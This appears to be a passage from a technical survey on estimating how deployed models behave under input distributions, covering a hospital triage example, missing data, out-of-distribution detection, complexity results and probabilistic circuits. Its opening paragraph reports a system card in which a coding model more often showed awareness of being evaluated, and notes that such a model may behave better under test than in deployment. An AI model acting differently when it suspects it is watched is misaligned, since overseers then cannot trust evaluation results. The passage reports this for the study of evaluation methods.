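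Agents are harder to simulate because their inputs include whatever their tools return. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, with a language model imitating the tools. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks), and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in deployment, so the 0.063% forecast could be too low. The ranking of the two models is more reliable, because Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither showed such awareness.

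### What each choice allows later

Some distributions make later computations much easier than others. When some inputs are missing, the operator has to condition on the observed ones. For a safety limit, the operator needs the probability of a region, meaning a set of inputs such as "temperature between 38 and 40 degrees and pulse above 120".

| Input distribution | Conditioning on part of the input | Probability of a range for each input |
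|---|---|---|
| Logged records | Keep the matching records, if any | Count the records |
| Density estimation tree | Exact and fast | Exact and fast |
| Probabilistic circuit | Exact and fast | Exact and fast |
| Normalizing flow or diffusion model | Generally hard | Usually an estimate from samples |
| Language model over prompts | Easy for the opening words, hard for later ones | Usually an estimate from samples |

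A density estimation tree cuts the input space into boxes and assigns a probability to each. A probabilistic circuit combines simple distributions through weighted sums and products. Normalizing flows and diffusion models are neural networks that turn random noise into realistic data and can describe images far better than a tree can. They are easy to sample from, but Peharz notes that inference in deep generative models is generally hard.

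The shape of the distribution also matters for continuous inputs. Most exact solvers of the kind Morettin and colleagues use require densities made of polynomial pieces, because sums, products and integrals of polynomials are easy to compute. A Gaussian, the usual choice for sensor noise, isn't piecewise polynomial, so the operator has to approximate it with polynomial pieces or give up exactness and sample. Conditioning on evidence also takes two integrals, one for the evidence and the property together and one for the evidence alone.

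A hospital that only wants its overall flag rate can run the model on its logs without this extra structure. The structure is useful when the evidence differs from patient to patient. Even then, a convenient distribution is not enough on its own, because the region where a neural network's output is unsafe may have a very complicated shape.

### Values missing for a reason

Ordinary conditioning uses the values that are present and ignores the fact that others are absent. Let R = 0 mean that a patient has no lactate result because nobody ordered the test. The correct distribution for the missing part m is then

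$$p(m\mid e,R=0)=\frac{p(m\mid e)\,P(R=0\mid e,m)}{\sum_{m'}p(m'\mid e)\,P(R=0\mid e,m')}.$$

If the chance of a missing result is the same for every m, given what the hospital has observed, that chance cancels and ordinary conditioning is correct. Statisticians call such data *missing at random*. The chance doesn't cancel when nurses act on an impression of illness that goes beyond the recorded signs. This is why the untested patient with fever and low oxygen was no longer flagged.

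Even very slight selection in who gets tested can change a decision. For an untested patient with fever and low oxygen, the expected prediction stays above 0.5 only if severe patients are at least 0.82 times as likely as others to go untested. With the test-ordering habits assumed for that patient (80% of severe patients tested, 20% of others), the ratio is 0.25.

Selection can also bias the fitted distribution. Under the same ordering habits, 26% of arrivals get the test, and 31% of those tested are severe cases. An analyst who fitted the distribution only to complete records would conclude that the model flags 8.1% of arrivals, when the true figure is 3.3%.

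More of the same logs wouldn't help, because they never contain the lactate levels of untested patients. The hospital could test a small random sample of the patients whom nurses would have left untested. If that isn't possible, it can include the nurses' decision to test in the distribution, state an assumption about how that decision depends on severity, and check how much the answer changes under other assumptions.

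### How far an error carries

Doubling the share of severe patients to 20% moved the flag rate from 3.3% to 5.6%, and there is a general limit on such changes. Let p and q be two input distributions and A the set of inputs for which a property holds. Then

$$p(A)-q(A)=\sum_{x\in A}\big[p(x)-q(x)\big]\;\le\sum_{x:\,p(x)>q(x)}\big[p(x)-q(x)\big]=\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|.$$

The inequality holds because the second sum leaves out every negative term and includes every positive one. The last step holds because p and q both sum to 1, so the total excess of p over q equals the total excess of q over p. The quantity on the right is the *total variation distance* between p and q. Swapping p and q gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two answers to any event query differ by at most this distance. The bound also applies to the expected prediction when the output lies between 0 and 1.

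The distance is 0.060 for the two versions of the hospital, and the flag rate changes by 0.023. Some properties change by the full 0.060. For example, the share of patients with low oxygen, or with both fever and high lactate, rises from 18.7% to 24.7%.

The limit is much weaker for conditional queries. After conditioning on evidence e, the answers can differ by up to the total variation distance divided by the larger of p(e) and q(e). Fever and low oxygen occur together in 7.5% of arrivals in one version and 12% in the other, which gives a limit of 0.50. The probability of high lactate given both signs changes only from 0.292 to 0.34, but the limit does not guarantee so small a change. The limit is also useless for rare failures. If a failure has probability one in 100,000 under p and the distance is 0.06, its true rate could be as high as 6%.

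An exact computation under the wrong distribution can therefore be less accurate than a rough estimate under the correct one. Suppose 20% of arrivals are actually severe. The exact answer under the old distribution is 3.3%, which is 2.3 percentage points too low. Simulating 100 patients from the correct distribution gives a typical error of the same size, and simulating 1,000 reduces it to about 0.7 points. An operator with a month to work on the problem would often do better to improve the distribution than to make the solver more exact.

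### Computing over a set of distributions

An operator who can't settle on one distribution can state a set of plausible ones, called a *credal set*, and find the lowest and highest answers across it. If the share of severe patients lies between 5% and 20%, the flag rate lies between 2.2% and 5.6%. Because the flag rate is a linear function of that share, the operator only needs to compute it at 5% and 20%.

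The range widens quickly when more numbers are uncertain. If the chances of low oxygen and high lactate could also be off by 0.1 in either direction for severe patients and by 0.05 for others, the flag rate could be anywhere from 1.0% to 8.8%. That is precise enough for a hospital that only needs to know whether the rate is below 10%, but too wide to help much with planning staff levels.

A set of distributions can also show which assumption a decision depends on. The patient with fever, low oxygen and a late lactate result has an expected prediction of 0.506 if 10% of arrivals are severe and 0.48 if 5% are. The prediction crosses the flag threshold when 8.4% are severe. If the hospital's 10% came from reviewing 200 patient charts, its margin of error is about four percentage points, so the hospital can't tell from those charts whether this patient should have a flag. Distinguishing 10% from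 8.4% with 95% confidence would take about 1,300 charts. Until then, it would be more honest to show the nurse that the case is borderline.

### Checking the distribution

The standard check is *held-out likelihood*. The analyst sets some records aside, fits the distribution to the rest, and computes the average log probability it assigns to the records set aside. A higher average is better. This score can rank two candidate distributions, but it can't show how far the better one is from the true distribution, because nobody knows the highest possible score.

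The average score also depends mostly on common inputs. If 20% of arrivals are severe, the correct distribution scores −1.575 per patient on average, and a distribution that assumes 10% scores −1.592. An analyst could easily dismiss this 1% gap, but the second distribution underestimates the flag rate by 41%.

Hiding a known value and predicting it from the others is a better check for queries about missing inputs, because it checks the conditional probabilities that those queries use. Among patients with fever and low oxygen, the hospital's distribution predicts high lactate in 29%. The analyst can compare this with the rate among such patients whose lactate was measured. But if nurses test mostly severe patients, about 36% of those tested will have high lactate, and a correct distribution will appear wrong. The check therefore requires lactate tests on randomly chosen patients, for the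 same reason that fitting does.

The operator can also compare predictions with fresh traffic, without waiting for labels. In 1,000 new arrivals, the hospital expects 33 flags, give or take 11. If it sees 56, the input distribution is out of date. The operator should compare the rate it cares about, since Leest and colleagues report that statistical tests for any difference between two samples raise too many alerts when set without domain knowledge.

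One comparison may not be enough, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within a single deployment than between successive models. However, the system's standing instructions also changed during those periods, which makes the finding harder to interpret. They suggest sampling conversations from the most recent traffic. That should suit an operator whose traffic shifts from month to month, but a hospital whose traffic changes during flu season would also want conversations from last winter.

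### Likelihood as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs

Low probability under a distribution fitted to past inputs is an unreliable alarm for unfamiliar inputs. In the triage example, the two least likely inputs are exactly the two that the model flags, so an alarm for any input with probability below 3% would go off only for the sickest patients. It would never go off for a broken data feed that reported three normal signs for everyone, because that is the most likely input.

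Deep generative models have a similar problem with images. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that such models can give higher likelihood to images from a foreign, or out-of-distribution (OOD), dataset than to images like those they were trained on. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that the effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the foreign ones. It also found that partly trained models usually detected foreign images better than fully trained ones, so fitting the training data more closely doesn't necessarily improve detection.

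*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several corrections that researchers have tried since. Some compare the likelihood with that of a second model, and others adjust for how complex the input is. A *typicality* test raises an alarm when likelihoods are unusually high or low. It would catch the broken feed, because a batch with only normal signs has an average log probability of −0.66, compared with −1.44 for real patients. The paper criticizes these methods for reducing everything to one or a few numbers. Its own method keeps the separate values from inside a probabilistic circuit and tests inputs in batches.

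The problem may be much smaller for tabular data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tested 47 tabular datasets and found that the problem was consistently rare. The paper attributes this to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than images. For images, *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) computed likelihood on the internal features of a pre-trained network instead of on pixels. With a good enough density model, this method performed about as well as the leading detectors.

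Using the classifier itself isn't a reliable way to detect out-of-distribution inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on the network's features scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. The researchers argue that classifiers can show whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, but that this differs from showing whether it came from another distribution. They also see fundamental limits in generative models.

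A hospital that records a few dozen signs per patient could reasonably use likelihood as one alarm, provided it checks for batches that look too normal as well as for strange patients. For images or free text, an operator should test the alarm on the kinds of out-of-distribution inputs most likely to turn up, and shouldn't treat the lack of an alarm as proof that the input distribution still applies.

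## Why exact answers take so much computation

The hospital's eight-row table illustrates an exact inference algorithm, which lists every input, runs the model on each one, and adds up the probabilities of the relevant rows. This works for any model and any distribution that assigns each input a probability, but the number of rows doubles with every extra yes/no input.

### How fast enumeration grows

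Suppose one evaluation of the model takes a microsecond. Thirty yes/no inputs have about 1.07 billion combinations, and evaluating them all takes 18 minutes. Forty inputs take 13 days, and fifty take 36 years. Running a thousand machines in parallel allows for only about ten more inputs in the same time.

Numeric inputs take even more computation because each one has many possible values. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) use a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1 as an example in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. Varying each input in steps of 0.01 gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, and the network's output is unsafe at 8,951 of them, or 87.7%. A network with ten inputs on the same grid would have about 10²⁰ points, and checking them all at a million per second would take 3.5 million years.

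A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token continuations. Boyd and colleagues measure the computation a sequence query needs by counting calls to the model. To find the probability that an event occurs exactly K steps from now, with V possible events at each step, an exact algorithm needs on the order of V^(K−1) calls. The exponent is K − 1 because a single call returns the probabilities of all possible next tokens. For ten steps with this vocabulary, that is about 2 × 10⁴² calls. Finding the probability that the event first occurs at step K takes almost as many calls, because it rules out only one token at each earlier step.

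The same query is much easier for a Markov chain, a model in which the next event depends only on the current one. All histories that end in the same event then give the same probabilities for what follows, so an algorithm can merge them and keep one running total per event. This takes about K × V² operations, or 25 billion, which would run in seven hours at a microsecond each. In a neural language model, two histories that end in the same word can give different probabilities for what follows, so the algorithm can't merge them.

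Some queries have a shortcut, so slow enumeration doesn't prove that a query is hard. For example, the average score inside the triage model's sigmoid, −2.59, can be calculated from three rates and three weights, without the table. With fifty inputs, the same calculation would take fifty multiplications.

### NP-hard and #P-hard

Computer scientists usually consider an algorithm fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The class NP contains yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. A computer can check one assignment quickly, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments.

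A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists, but this is unproven.

The class #P contains the counting versions of NP decision problems, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. A problem is *#P-hard* if it is at least as hard as counting those assignments, and *#P-complete* if it also belongs to #P. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a count shows whether any solutions exist. It can also be hard when deciding is trivial. Setting every variable to true always satisfies a formula of ands and ors without negations, but counting the solutions is #P-hard even when each clause has only two variables (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020, *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*).

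If all inputs are equally likely, the probability of a failure is the number of failing inputs divided by the total number of inputs. An algorithm that computes this probability exactly can therefore also count the failing inputs.

### Turning a formula into a network

To prove that a problem is hard, researchers use a *reduction*, which translates every case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one. Marzari and colleagues adapt a reduction that Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It turns any formula into a neural network made of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). Here is how it works on a small formula with three clauses:

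$$(x_1 \lor x_2)\;\land\;(\lnot x_1 \lor x_3)\;\land\;(\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

1. Replace each negated variable ¬x with 1 − x.
2. For each clause, add up its terms q and compute 1 − max(0, 1 − Σq). The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
3. Add the results for all the clauses.

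After simplification, the network is

$$N(x) = 3-\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)-\max(0,\,x_1-x_3)-\max(0,\,x_2+x_3-1).$$

Each hidden unit outputs 1 when its clause is false and 0 when it is true, so the network outputs 3 only if the input satisfies the whole formula:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | False clause | N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | first | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | first | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | third | 2 |
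| 1 | 0 | 0 | second | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | second | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | third | 2 |

Suppose an output of 3 counts as unsafe. If the eight possible inputs are equally likely, the probability of an unsafe output is 2/8. Multiplying that probability by 8 gives 2, the number of solutions.

A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with n inputs and m hidden units, so the translation is quick. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing the probability of an unsafe output would therefore make it possible to count the solutions of any formula in polynomial time. This is why Marzari and colleagues conclude that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete when the inputs take discrete values. The restriction to discrete values matters for this network because setting all three inputs to 0.5 also produces an output of 3 but doesn't correspond to any solution.

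Verifying a network under an arbitrary input distribution includes the uniform case, so it is #P-hard too, as Boetius and colleagues point out.

### Simple models can also be hard

Replacing a neural network with a simpler model doesn't always make exact answers easy to compute. In *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, Khosravi and colleagues show that computing the expected prediction can be #P-hard even when either the classifier or the input distribution is simple. In one case, the inputs are uniformly distributed, but the classifier can test any logical condition. In the other, the classifier returns the value of one input, but the distribution can be any probabilistic graphical model, a family that includes Bayesian networks.

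They also prove that computing the expected prediction is NP-hard for logistic regression under a naive Bayes distribution, the pairing in the triage example. Evaluating a logistic regression and computing a probability in a naive Bayes model each take linear time, so the difficulty comes from combining them. Their proof multiplies the score by a large constant, which makes the sigmoid almost a step from 0 to 1 at the threshold. The expected prediction then approaches the probability that the score crosses the threshold. For naive Bayes models, that is a same-decision probability, which earlier work had already shown to be NP-hard to compute.

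A year later, Van den Broeck and colleagues strengthened this result by proving that computing the expected prediction of a logistic regression is #P-hard even under a uniform distribution. They used a reduction from counting solutions to the number partitioning problem, in which a list of numbers must be split into two groups with equal sums.

Averages of logistic regressions can be used to count the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 2 and 3 add up to 8, so each group must sum to 4. Four yes/no inputs indicate which numbers go in the first group, whose sum is s = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 3x₄. The logistic regression sigmoid(20(s − 3.5)) is almost 1 when s is at least 4 and almost 0 otherwise, and sigmoid(20(s − 4.5)) does the same for s of at least 5. Their averages over the 16 possible inputs are 9/16 and 7/16, to within a tiny error.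 The difference, 2/16, is the share of inputs for which s is exactly 4. These two inputs put {1, 3} or {2, 2} in the first group, which is the same split with the groups swapped. A fast way to average logistic regressions would therefore also be a fast way to count equal splits.

The example also shows that two queries about the same model can differ greatly in difficulty. Averaging s is easy, but finding the probability that s reaches 4 requires counting combinations. For a linear model with independent inputs, computing the mean takes linear time, while computing the probability of crossing a threshold is #P-hard in general.

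| Model | Input distribution | Query | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Independent inputs | Expected prediction | Linear time |
| Decision tree or random forest | Independent inputs | Expected prediction | Polynomial time |
| Any model that runs in polynomial time | Logged records, equally weighted | Expected prediction | One pass over the records |
| Logistic regression | Uniform | Expected prediction | #P-hard |
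| Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | Expected prediction | NP-hard, and #P-hard because uniform inputs are a special case |
| Model that returns one input | Any graphical model | Expected prediction | #P-hard |
| ReLU network | Uniform over discrete inputs | Number of unsafe inputs | #P-complete |

Exact answers are easy to compute for decision trees because every input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. If the features are independent, the probability of a path is a product of a few numbers, and the expected prediction is the sum over leaves of that probability times the leaf's value. A random forest averages many trees, so its expected prediction is the average of theirs.

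Explanations can be harder to compute than predictions. SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages over every order of revealing them. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, for independent inputs, computing these scores is exactly as hard as computing the expected prediction. When logged records supply the input distribution instead, computing the expected prediction takes one pass over the records, but computing the SHAP scores is #P-hard even for a model that depends on only one input. The SHAP scores a dashboard shows for a large model are therefore almost certainly approximations or rely on simplifying assumptions about the inputs.

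### Queries with one problem inside another

Some of the queries in the earlier catalogue combine a search with a sum, or one sum with another, and complexity theory has classes for these. The class PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. *MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods* (2013) describes PP as the yes/no version of #P. Whether a probability exceeds a threshold is also a question of this kind.

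An *oracle* is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question in some class in a single step. NP^PP contains the problems that would be in NP if the algorithm that checks a proposed answer could consult an oracle for PP, and PP^PP is defined the same way for majority questions. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) matches four queries on Bayesian networks with four questions about formulas. Each query is complete for its class, and each class contains the ones above it in the table.

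| Query on a Bayesian network | Matching question about a formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Is any complete assignment more probable than k? | Does any assignment satisfy it? | NP |
| Is the probability of one value above k? | Do most assignments satisfy it? | PP |
| Is any assignment to some of the variables more probable than k? | Is there a setting of y for which most settings of z satisfy it? | NP^PP |
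| Is the same-decision probability above k? | For most settings of y, do most settings of z satisfy it? | PP^PP |

The most probable complete assignment can give the wrong answer to a question about only some of the variables. Take a patient with a fever and high lactate whose oxygen nobody has measured. The most probable complete description is "not severe, normal oxygen", with probability 0.0243. If the hospital asks only about severity, it has to add up the probabilities for the two possible oxygen readings. The totals are 0.032 for severe and 0.027 for not severe, so the illness is more likely to be severe than not. Each sum here has only two terms because one sign is unmeasured, but with fifty unmeasured signs, checking even one candidate answer requires a sum that is itself hard to compute.

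Computing a same-decision probability requires a similar sum, which adds up the probabilities of all the possible observations that would leave the decision unchanged. Checking whether an observation would change the decision requires computing the belief after that observation, and in a Bayesian network this may take another long sum.

This nesting is often unnecessary for a deployed classifier. To check whether the decision would stand once *all* the missing inputs were known, the operator needs only one run of the classifier for each completion. One sum gives the current decision, and another gives the share of completions that agree with it. The nesting is needed when the operator plans to measure only some of the missing inputs. If the hospital orders an oxygen test but no lactate test, the decision after each oxygen result depends on an expected prediction over lactate. To choose the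 next test, the hospital has to solve a problem of this form for every candidate test.

Enumeration goes through the same combinations whether or not the sums are nested. The higher complexity classes matter to someone looking for a faster method than enumeration, because a method that works for a single sum may not help when that sum is inside a search or another sum.

### Why approximation can be just as hard

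An operator seldom needs an exact probability, so it seems reasonable to trade some accuracy for speed. How much this helps depends on the kind of error allowed. An *additive* error of 0.01 puts the answer within one percentage point of the true probability, while a *relative* error of 50% puts it between half and one and a half times the true probability. If the true failure rate is one in a million, an answer of zero meets the additive requirement but not the relative one.

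When there is no evidence to condition on, estimating an event's probability to within a small additive error takes little computation. About 10,000 random samples are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the model has ten input variables or ten thousand.

An estimate with a relative error of at most 50% must be zero exactly when the true probability is zero. For the network built from a formula, such an estimate would therefore reveal whether the formula has any solution, which is an NP-complete problem. If a formula with 100 variables has exactly one solution, the probability of an unsafe output is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and random testing would need around 10³⁰ inputs to find one. Rare but possible failures, which safety engineers worry about most, are therefore also the worst case for relative error.

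A threshold question can be hard even when the probability is large. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* makes this point about PP. The fraction of satisfying assignments may differ from one half by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the size of the formula, so repeated random trials may need exponential time to determine whether the fraction is above or below one half. Similarly, an operator who asks whether a failure rate is below 1% will get a quick answer if the rate is 0.2% or 5%, but not if it is 0.99999%.

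Additive error stops being cheap once there is evidence. Take any formula with s solutions, and add a fair coin z. Suppose the evidence e is that some check passed. When z = 1, the check passes for every input that satisfies the formula. When z = 0, it passes for only one input, the one with every variable true. If all inputs are equally likely, then

$$P(z=1\mid e)=\frac{s}{s+1}.$$

This probability is 0 if the formula has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has one. An estimate with an additive error below 1/4 would tell these cases apart, so guaranteeing even that much accuracy is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and Dan Roth published related results on approximate reasoning in 1996.

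Constructions like this one work because the evidence can be extremely unlikely. One proof in *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016) conditions on evidence with probability 2^(−2n²), where n grows with the size of the formula. At n = 5, this probability is already below one in 10¹⁵. Ordinary evidence can also be very unlikely. If a patient record holds forty readings, each with probability 0.7 given the ones before it, the probability of the whole record is about one in 1.6 million. A program that simulated patients at random and kept those who matched would find about one match per 1.6 million attempts. A naive Bayes distribution doesn't require this simulation because conditioning on the readings directly is easy, but long evidence is a serious obstacle for distributions without such structure.

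### What a hardness result leaves open

These results describe the worst case in a whole family of problems and how the computation grows with size, so they don't establish how hard any particular model is to analyze. A trained triage model, for example, is unlikely to encode a logic puzzle. Boetius and colleagues likewise note that the #P-hardness of their own problem doesn't settle which verification tasks are solvable in practice.

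Some exact answers are easy to compute because few inputs are missing. If a model has fifty yes/no inputs and the record contains forty of them, there are only 1,024 ways to fill in the other ten, and running the model on all of them takes about a millisecond. The number of weights affects how long each run takes, but not how many runs are needed.

Logistic regression is often much easier than its #P-hardness suggests, because the hard cases require weights with more and more digits as the number of inputs grows. With fifty yes/no inputs and weights between −5 and 5, rounded to two decimals, the score can take at most about 25,000 values. An algorithm can process the inputs one at a time, tracking the probability of each possible running total, and apply the sigmoid at the end. Under a naive Bayes distribution, the signs are independent given severity, so the algorithm runs once for severe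 patients and once for the others. This takes about 2.5 million updates, or a few seconds at a microsecond each, compared with 36 years for enumeration. Rounding can shift a score by up to 0.25, which may be too much near the threshold. Each extra decimal makes this error ten times smaller and the calculation ten times longer.

The structure of the distribution can reduce the computation even more. This structure can be drawn as a graph with a node for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear together in one of the distribution's local probability tables. An exact algorithm can remove variables one at a time by summing over their values. Removing a variable creates a new table that covers all its neighbours, so the amount of computation depends on how large these neighbourhoods become. *Treewidth* is the size of the largest neighbourhood under the best removal order.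 Peharz notes that exact reasoning in graphical models takes time exponential in the treewidth, but for a fixed treewidth the time grows only modestly with the number of variables.

A chain of fifty yes/no variables has treewidth 1. Its tables have at most four entries, so the whole calculation takes a few hundred operations. A ten-by-ten grid has treewidth 10 and needs tables with about 2,000 entries, even though its 100 variables have 10³⁰ combinations.

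Treewidth also helps explain why the triage pairing is hard. A naive Bayes model has treewidth 1 because each sign is connected only to severity. Logistic regression depends on all the signs at once, which connects every sign to every other, so with fifty signs the combined graph has treewidth 50. Rounding the weights makes the problem easy despite the high treewidth, so small treewidth is sufficient for fast inference but not necessary.

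For language models, the useful property is low *entropy*, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. As a rough rule, if the continuations of a prompt have a total entropy of h bits, most of the probability lies on about 2^h of them. Ten tokens with one bit of entropy each give about 1,000 likely continuations, while ten with five bits each give about 10¹⁵. Boyd and colleagues observe that a small subset of sequences often holds most of the probability. In their GPT-2 examples, open-ended prompts generally had longer tails than simple ones. Adding up only the likely sequences leaves out the tail of unlikely ones, so the sum is a lower bound on an event's probability. That bound may be no help if the event is rare.

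Engineers can also use a reduction to answer a question about a Bayesian network, by translating the question into a weighted count of a formula's solutions and running a program built for counting. Darwiche reports that this approach is the state of the art for some networks, such as those with many probabilities equal to 0 or 1. The programs still take exponential time in the worst case, but many real problems take much less.

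### Hardness on a live system

Deployment makes this harder because the evidence, here a patient's readings, changes with every request, so the sum for one patient can rarely be reused for the next. The triage model's lookup table needs only 27 entries. A table for twenty inputs would need 3.5 billion, which a large server could hold, but one for thirty would need about 200 trillion.

Time limits also restrict how many missing inputs enumeration can cover. If the hospital allows 100 milliseconds for an answer, a model that runs in a microsecond can evaluate 100,000 completions, enough for 16 missing yes/no inputs. If a processor must handle 100 patients per second, each patient gets 10 milliseconds, enough for 13. A neural network that takes a millisecond per run could cover only three in those 10 milliseconds. The operator may also want several answers from one request, such as the expected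 prediction, the same-decision probability and the best next test. Enumeration can reuse its model runs for all of these, but a shortcut designed for one query may not work for the others.

Updates add to the computation because they make earlier exact results out of date. If the hospital retrains its model, the probabilities in the triage table stay the same, but it has to run the model on every input again to replace the outputs. If the patient population shifts, the hospital can keep the old outputs and weight them by the new probabilities, which usually takes less computation.

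## Exact answers from models with restricted structure

A table of every combination of thirty yes/no signs has more than a billion rows. Under a naive Bayes distribution, a hospital can find the probability of any set of readings with at most about sixty multiplications. It adds the probability that a patient is severe and has those readings to the probability that a patient is not severe and has them. Probabilistic circuits extend this shortcut to much richer distributions.

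### The triage distribution as a circuit

A probabilistic circuit is a graph with three kinds of node. A leaf holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable. A product node multiplies its inputs, and a sum node adds its inputs using fixed weights. The triage distribution needs one sum over two products:

$$p(x_1,x_2,x_3)=0.1\;a_1(x_1)\,a_2(x_2)\,a_3(x_3)\;+\;0.9\;b_1(x_1)\,b_2(x_2)\,b_3(x_3)$$

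The a leaves hold the chances for a severe patient, and the b leaves hold the chances for anyone else. For example, a₁ returns 0.8 for a fever and 0.2 for no fever, while b₁ returns 0.3 and 0.7.

The triage model flags patients with low oxygen and high lactate, whether or not they have a fever. To leave fever open, set both X1 leaves to 1, which is what each leaf's two values add up to. A single pass through the circuit then gives the flag rate:

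$$0.1\cdot 1\cdot 0.6\cdot 0.4+0.9\cdot 1\cdot 0.1\cdot 0.1=0.033$$

With thirty signs, the circuit has 62 edges, and a pass uses each edge once no matter how many signs are missing. One pass is enough here because the model flags exactly those inputs with two fixed values. A model that flagged inputs with any two of the three signs would need three passes, and a complicated model could need an enormous number.

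Conditioning a circuit on evidence changes its weights but not its graph. Peharz's rule multiplies each weight of a sum node by the probability that its branch assigns to the evidence, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For a patient with a fever and low oxygen, the two weights become 0.1 × 0.48 and 0.9 × 0.03, or 0.64 and 0.36 after rescaling. The result is a circuit for lactate alone, and a pass through it gives 0.292, as before.

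The signs are independent within each product but correlated in the weighted sum of the products. Larger circuits, with many layers of sums and products, can capture far more complicated correlations. Software can learn both the graph and the weights from data.

### Which restriction makes which query fast

Summing over a graph of sums and products is fast because of restrictions on the graph. Without them, it is no easier than summing over any other model.

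A circuit is *smooth* if all the inputs of each sum node cover the same variables, and *decomposable* if the inputs of each product node share no variables. These restrictions let an algorithm push the sum over a missing variable down to the leaves, passing it to every branch of a sum node but only to the one factor of a product node that contains the variable. This would fail if two factors shared a variable. For example, multiplying a₁ by itself and summing over fever gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, whereas replacing each copy with its own sum, 1, gives 1.

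A circuit is *deterministic* if each sum node has at most one non-zero term for any complete input. An algorithm can then find the most probable input in one pass by replacing every sum with a maximum. The triage circuit isn't deterministic, because both severe and other patients can show any combination of signs. Taking the maximum anyway correctly picks the input with no signs, but gives it a probability of 0.5103 instead of 0.5151, because it leaves out the severe patients who show no signs. In a larger circuit, such omissions can lead to the wrong input.

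*Structured decomposability* requires any two products that cover the same variables to split them the same way. A *variable tree* records the splits. For the triage inputs, the tree might first separate fever from oxygen and lactate, then separate oxygen from lactate. If two circuits follow the same tree, an algorithm can combine them node by node.

| Restriction | Queries that become fast |
|---|---|
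| Smooth and decomposable | Probability of a partial input, conditioning, means and covariances of the inputs |
| Also deterministic | Most probable complete input |
| Structured decomposable, with a variable tree shared by two circuits | Probability that a logical condition holds, expected output of a regression circuit |

A circuit that meets these restrictions can represent any distribution, but Peharz notes that some distributions with a compact graphical model need an exponentially large circuit.

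### Averaging a model's output over a circuit

To compute an expected prediction, the algorithm has to break up the deployed model and the input distribution together. In *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions*, Khosravi and colleagues do this for models that are themselves circuits.

They build on the logistic circuit, a classifier introduced by Liang and Van den Broeck (2019) in *Learning Logistic Circuits*. A logistic circuit is a graph of AND and OR gates with a number on every wire that enters an OR gate. An input activates at most one wire under each OR gate. The score is the sum of the numbers on the active wires that lead to the output, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability. In one of their examples, these numbers are −5.8, 2.3, 3.9 and 1.5, so the score is 1.9 and the probability is 0.87. Every logistic regression, including the triage model, can be written as a logistic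 circuit. A logistic circuit without the final sigmoid is called a *regression circuit*.

The algorithm starts at the top of both graphs and works down through pairs of nodes, n from the distribution and m from the regression circuit. Let P(n, m) be the probability, under n, that m is active. Let E(n, m) be the average score that m contributes, counting zero when m is inactive. Where a sum node meets an OR gate, with weights θ in the distribution and numbers φ in the model,

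$$E(n,m)=\sum_i\theta_i\sum_j\big[E(i,j)+\varphi_j\,P(i,j)\big].$$

Where a product node meets an AND gate, the left and right halves (L and R) involve different variables, so

$$E(n,m)=P(n_L,m_L)\,E(n_R,m_R)+P(n_R,m_R)\,E(n_L,m_L).$$

For severe patients, the triage score averages −3.5 + 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = −0.7. For everyone else it averages −2.8. Weighting these by 0.1 and 0.9 gives −2.59, the mean score calculated earlier.

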